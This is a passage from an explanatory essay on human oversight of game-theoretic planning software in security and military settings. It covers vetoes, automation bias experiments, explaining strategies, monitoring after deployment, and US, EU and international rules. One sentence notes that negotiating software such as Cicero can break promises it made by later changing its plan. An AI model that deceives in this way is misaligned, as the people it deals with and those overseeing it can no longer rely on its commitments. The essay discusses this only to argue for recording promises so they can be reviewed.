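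This reply is convincing for payoffs, provided that the planner tries more than one range. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) treats the level of uncertainty as a setting between zero, where the players trust the original game, and one, where they allow for the maximum uncertainty. The defender can vary her range in the same way. Raising the upper limit from 8 to 10 would change her probability from 0.556 to 0.5, an even split between the sites, and raise her guaranteed limit on losses from 4.44 to 5. She can then decide whether protection against the extra 2 is worth raising that limit by 0.56. If the strategy hardly changes across all the ranges that her experts consider plausible, they don't need to agree on one.

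Strategies that allow for a wrong model help much less when the model is missing moves. An analyst can add a move called "some other attack" with a wide range of losses. The forecast would then better reflect the analyst's uncertainty, but the defender still wouldn't know where to send her patrol, because nobody has identified the site.

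## Human oversight of strategic software

Somebody who has worked at the port for years might notice a site missing from the model, which no solver could do, and that is a good reason to keep people involved. Having a person approve each recommendation makes poor use of what people know, because a reviewer can learn very little from a single move drawn from a mixed strategy.

### Judging a bluff

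In the earlier poker example, a player holds either a certain winner or nothing, and she can bet 100 chips into a pot of 100 or check, which ends the hand. If both kinds of hand are equally likely, in equilibrium she bets all her winners and half her worthless hands, and her opponent calls half her bets.

Suppose a reviewer watches a player bluff, get called, and lose 100 chips. The bluff looks like a mistake because checking would have lost nothing. Bluffing also earns zero on average, the same as checking, because it wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half. The reviewer might conclude that a ban on bluffing would not reduce the player's winnings.

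The table shows her average winnings per hand under three rules for worthless hands.

| With a worthless hand | Opponent calls half her bets | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Bet half the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always bet | 75 | 100 | 50 |

All three rules earn 75 as long as the opponent keeps calling half the time. But if she never bluffs, he will learn to fold, and each winning hand will earn her 100 instead of an average of 150. The benefit of bluffing appears in the hands where she isn't bluffing, so someone who reviewed only the bluffs would miss it.

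The reviewer also can't tell from one hand whether the program is bluffing too often, because a program that bet every worthless hand would have made the same bet. If the program bet 70% of its worthless hands instead of 50%, a reviewer would need to see about 37 of them to have a good chance of noticing. Having the program record its probabilities before it randomly selects a move is much easier.

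### Vetoes and forbidden moves

At the port, the program sends the guard to the second site one day in three, which leaves the more valuable site unguarded. A supervisor who has to sign the schedule may well object, and each veto will look prudent on the day. But if he overrules half of these assignments, the guard is at the first site with probability 5/6, and an attacker who has watched the patrols will go to the second. The defender's worst-case average loss then rises from 3.33 to 4.17.

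A supervisor is sometimes right to veto the solver's recommendation. He may know, for example, that a fence is down at one site this morning, which the game model leaves out. Asking him to write down the missing fact would help to separate these vetoes from those that come only from discomfort with randomness. If the same fact keeps coming up, it belongs in the model.

A supervisor can do more good by reviewing the list of possible moves before the program picks one at random. Any move with a positive probability may come up, so each has to be acceptable. This kind of review works well for enforcing legal limits. Under the laws of war, a feigned attack is a lawful ruse, but pretending to surrender in order to kill the enemy is a crime. Scoring a solver on surprise does not separate the two, so someone has to remove false surrender from its list of moves.

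Promises made by negotiating software are harder to approve in advance because the program can later change its plan and break them, as Cicero could. A reviewer therefore needs a record of each promise, the program's plan when it made the promise, and what it did next.

### Whether people catch bad advice

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily *automation bias*. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students still followed it roughly two thirds of the time.

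In a 2007 experiment closer to military planning, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people make targeting decisions in a simulated command post. The software either organised the relevant information or recommended what to do, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, errors in the recommendations reduced people's accuracy more than errors in the information did. At 60%, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. The sample is small, but the result suggests that planners should see the information behind a recommendation and that a good track record can make rare errors harder to catch.

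Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't show how trained officers would behave, but it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make over-reliance worse.

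People also reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. An equilibrium strategy regularly makes apparent mistakes, such as failed bluffs and attacks on a site that happened to be empty. A supervisor may lose faith in a sound strategy after a run of these.

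The students in the flight task could have found the correct answer by reading the gauges. Reviewers of a single move from a mixed strategy, such as posting the guard at the second site today, have no comparable way to check it, so they probably do worse than the students did.

Making reviewers accountable may help. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others that they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors. An organisation that wants the same effect has to hold reviewers responsible for something they can check.

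### The model, the strategy and its use

A person can oversee the game model, the strategy that the solver computes from it, or the way people use that strategy.

Computers are better than people at checking a solver's strategy for weaknesses. In poker, best response tests exposed weaknesses that years of competitions had missed. Libratus's professional opponents did find some, but they had thousands of hands and a strong incentive to look for them.

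It is fairly easy to check from records whether officers are following the schedule. Over 90 days the guard should be at the first site about 60 times, and a count below 51 or above 69 would suggest that somebody is not following it. Compliance records can't show whether the situation is still the one the planners modelled, since officers can follow an outdated plan perfectly.

A reviewer's own knowledge is most useful for checking the game model. A port manager can say whether the second site might be worth 8, though she can't tell whether 2/3 is the right probability. For reviewers to make such checks, every payoff needs a record of who set it, when, on what evidence and how far off it might be. One case study by Walsh and colleagues uses game theory to help people plan the rescue of isolated personnel. Its inputs include tables of how strongly actions cause or prevent one another's success,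 and a rescue specialist with no training in game theory could dispute their entries.

A fatal accident in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the difference between reviewing a model and reviewing its output. A US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software, which was not a game solver, had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the classification rules were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the threat Iraq was known to pose. An analyst could have reviewed those rules before the war, with far more time than the battery's crew had to review the classification.

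People reviewing the model can still miss errors, because they find it easier to check the entries in front of them than to notice what is missing. Reviewers should probably write their own list of the attacker's moves before they see the planner's. They also need the authority to change the model, since commanders can ignore a correct warning, as they did General Prételat's. None of the experiments above tested people on a game model, so the case for having people review the model rests on what each task requires, not on a direct comparison.

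### Explaining a strategy

Military buyers want more than a list of probabilities. The 2026 solicitation, as G2Xchange reproduces it, describes "black box" solutions as hard for commanders to trust or certify.

The most useful way to explain an equilibrium strategy is usually to show what the opponent would do if the player did something else. If a manager asks why the guard should be at the first site two thirds of the time, the program can show her two alternatives. If the guard is there 60% of the time, the attacker does best by attacking the first site, and the average loss is 4.00. At 75%, he does best by attacking the second, and the average loss is 3.75. She can check both figures by hand. The same method works for the bluff. In a large game, a commander could propose the plan he prefers, and the program could compute the enemy's best reply to it.

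Another approach is to build the strategy from parts that people can read. In 2022 Dimitris Bertsimas and Alex Paskov combined CFR with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple questions about the poker hand. Their program beat Slumbot, a former winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Readable strategies can therefore be strong, although a match against one opponent doesn't show how exploitable they are.

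An officer can more easily check and change a plan built from doctrinal parts, such as a feint, a screen or a resupply. She knows what a screen requires, so she can point out that a unit lacks the fuel for it, and she can replace one part without discarding the whole plan. But she can't tell from the parts alone why the plan uses the feint 30% of the time. That depends on how the enemy would respond if the feint were used 20% or 40% of the time, so she also needs to see how the plan compares with those alternatives.

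A clear explanation can also make oversight worse. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions, so the result may not apply to military staffs. Game solvers still carry this risk, because the explanation of why 2/3 beats 60% and 75% is correct within the model and would be just as persuasive at a port with a third site that the model omits.

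A better explanation would show the manager what could overturn the plan. In the two-site game, any unguarded site worth more than 3.33 would overturn it. The program can therefore prompt her to say whether an attack anywhere else would cause a loss greater than that, which she can answer without understanding minimax.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once people start to use a strategy, they can compare its results with the solver's forecast. Suppose the forecast is an average loss of 3.3 per incident, the true average is 5.3, and losses vary from one incident to the next with a standard deviation of 4. This is close to the two-site game when the second site is really worth 8 and every attacker goes there. A defender wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects the problem 80% of the time. The number of incidents she needs is about

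$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times4}{5.3-3.3}\right)^2\approx25$$

The two numbers in the inner brackets are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If the true average were 4.3, the gap would be half as large and she would need about 99 incidents. A metro system may see 25 fare evaders in a morning, but a port attacked once every two years would need 50 years to record 25 attacks, and by then the attackers, the cargo and probably the port would have changed. If she runs the test after every incident, she also needs a stricter threshold, because repeated testing produces more false alarms.

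Good results are even harder to interpret. In a zero-sum game, 3.33 is the most the defender should lose on average to even the most capable attacker, so a lower average may only mean that no capable attacker has tried yet. If every attacker happens to choose the first site, the average loss will be 3.33, as forecast, and the error at the second site will go unnoticed.

The defender can learn much faster by checking individual entries in the game model. In the model, an attack on the second site when it is unguarded causes a loss of 5. If the first such attack causes a loss of 8, she already has good reason to doubt that entry. Real losses are noisy, but if they vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the same test needs only three attacks on the unguarded site. Averaging over all incidents loses this information, because most of the variation comes from where the guard happened to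 be.

An attack by a route missing from the model is an even stronger signal. A single attempt, even a failed one, proves that the model's list of moves is incomplete. Planners needn't wait for a serious loss before revisiting the model. They should do so if an intruder is photographed at the third site or tries and fails to get in there. They should also revisit it when the inputs change, such as when the cargo at the second site becomes more valuable, the guard stops fewer intruders in a drill than assumed, or officers can't keep to their schedule.

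Monitoring works only if someone is required to act on it. Before deployment, the organisation should decide which signals should trigger a suspension of the strategy, who can suspend it and what people will do while it is suspended. The best fallback is often the previous schedule, provided it wasn't based on the same bad assumption.

### Whether US weapons rules reach planning software

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main US policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further operator intervention. Most such systems need approval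 from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need.

Several of its requirements would suit an equilibrium solver well. Testing must show that a system works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Before a system enters use, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A system also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved, which covers most of the ways a game model can go out of date.

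But the directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it almost certainly does not cover a solver that gives a staff officer a campaign plan. It also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, which would leave out most software for network defence.

It is less clear how the directive applies to targeting software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue possible targets to an operator or rank the selected ones, so long as the operator decides which to engage. A solver built into such a weapon would fall under the directive but would not need the senior review. If the solver ran on a separate computer at headquarters and sent the same ranking by message, there would be much less reason, based on the text, to apply the directive. If a weapon engaged targets chosen by the solver without an operator selecting them, the weapon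 and solver together would look like an autonomous weapon system.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research organisation, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. Under either change, the definitions could cover a solver that picks targets but would probably still exclude a planner that recommends where to send an army.

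The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He thus treats bad advice as a danger even when a person gives the final order.

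The memorandum applies to planning software because it covers AI throughout the national security agencies. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives. A solver with the wrong payoffs could meet both definitions. Robustness is more demanding because it includes performance outside the intended conditions, and controllability requires being able to monitor outcomes and correct the system. Operators of a port that is attacked once every two years would struggle to show that a solver is robust or controllable.

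Congress has also set requirements beyond weapons: according to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Whether the framework helps detect a misspecified game depends on whether assessors examine where the software's game model came from as well as the software itself.

### European and international rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The exemption would no longer apply if a police force or port authority used the same solver for civilian security. The Act's strictest duties would still depend on whether that use is on its list of high-risk uses, and ordinary patrol scheduling is not clearly on it. The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that human overseers can interpret the output,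 disregard it and stop the system. It also lists automation bias as something overseers should be aware of, though the experiments suggest that awareness alone may not help much.

Responsibility under international law is a further difficulty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. He argues that international criminal law ties intent to a particular attack, whereas the operators had chosen only a category of target. Others maintain that commanders who deploy such a weapon remain responsible under existing law. The drone was not running an equilibrium solver, but a planner who sets payoffs and lets software choose the moves is in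 a similar position, since she makes her main decisions before anyone knows which attack will follow. A record of who set each payoff would at least show what those decisions were.

States were due to decide in Geneva in November whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' draft because it assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

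The United States and China have said less, and in more general terms. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement explains what involvement or control requires. An officer who had one minute to approve a plan and had never seen the payoffs behind it would arguably satisfy Bessent's version.
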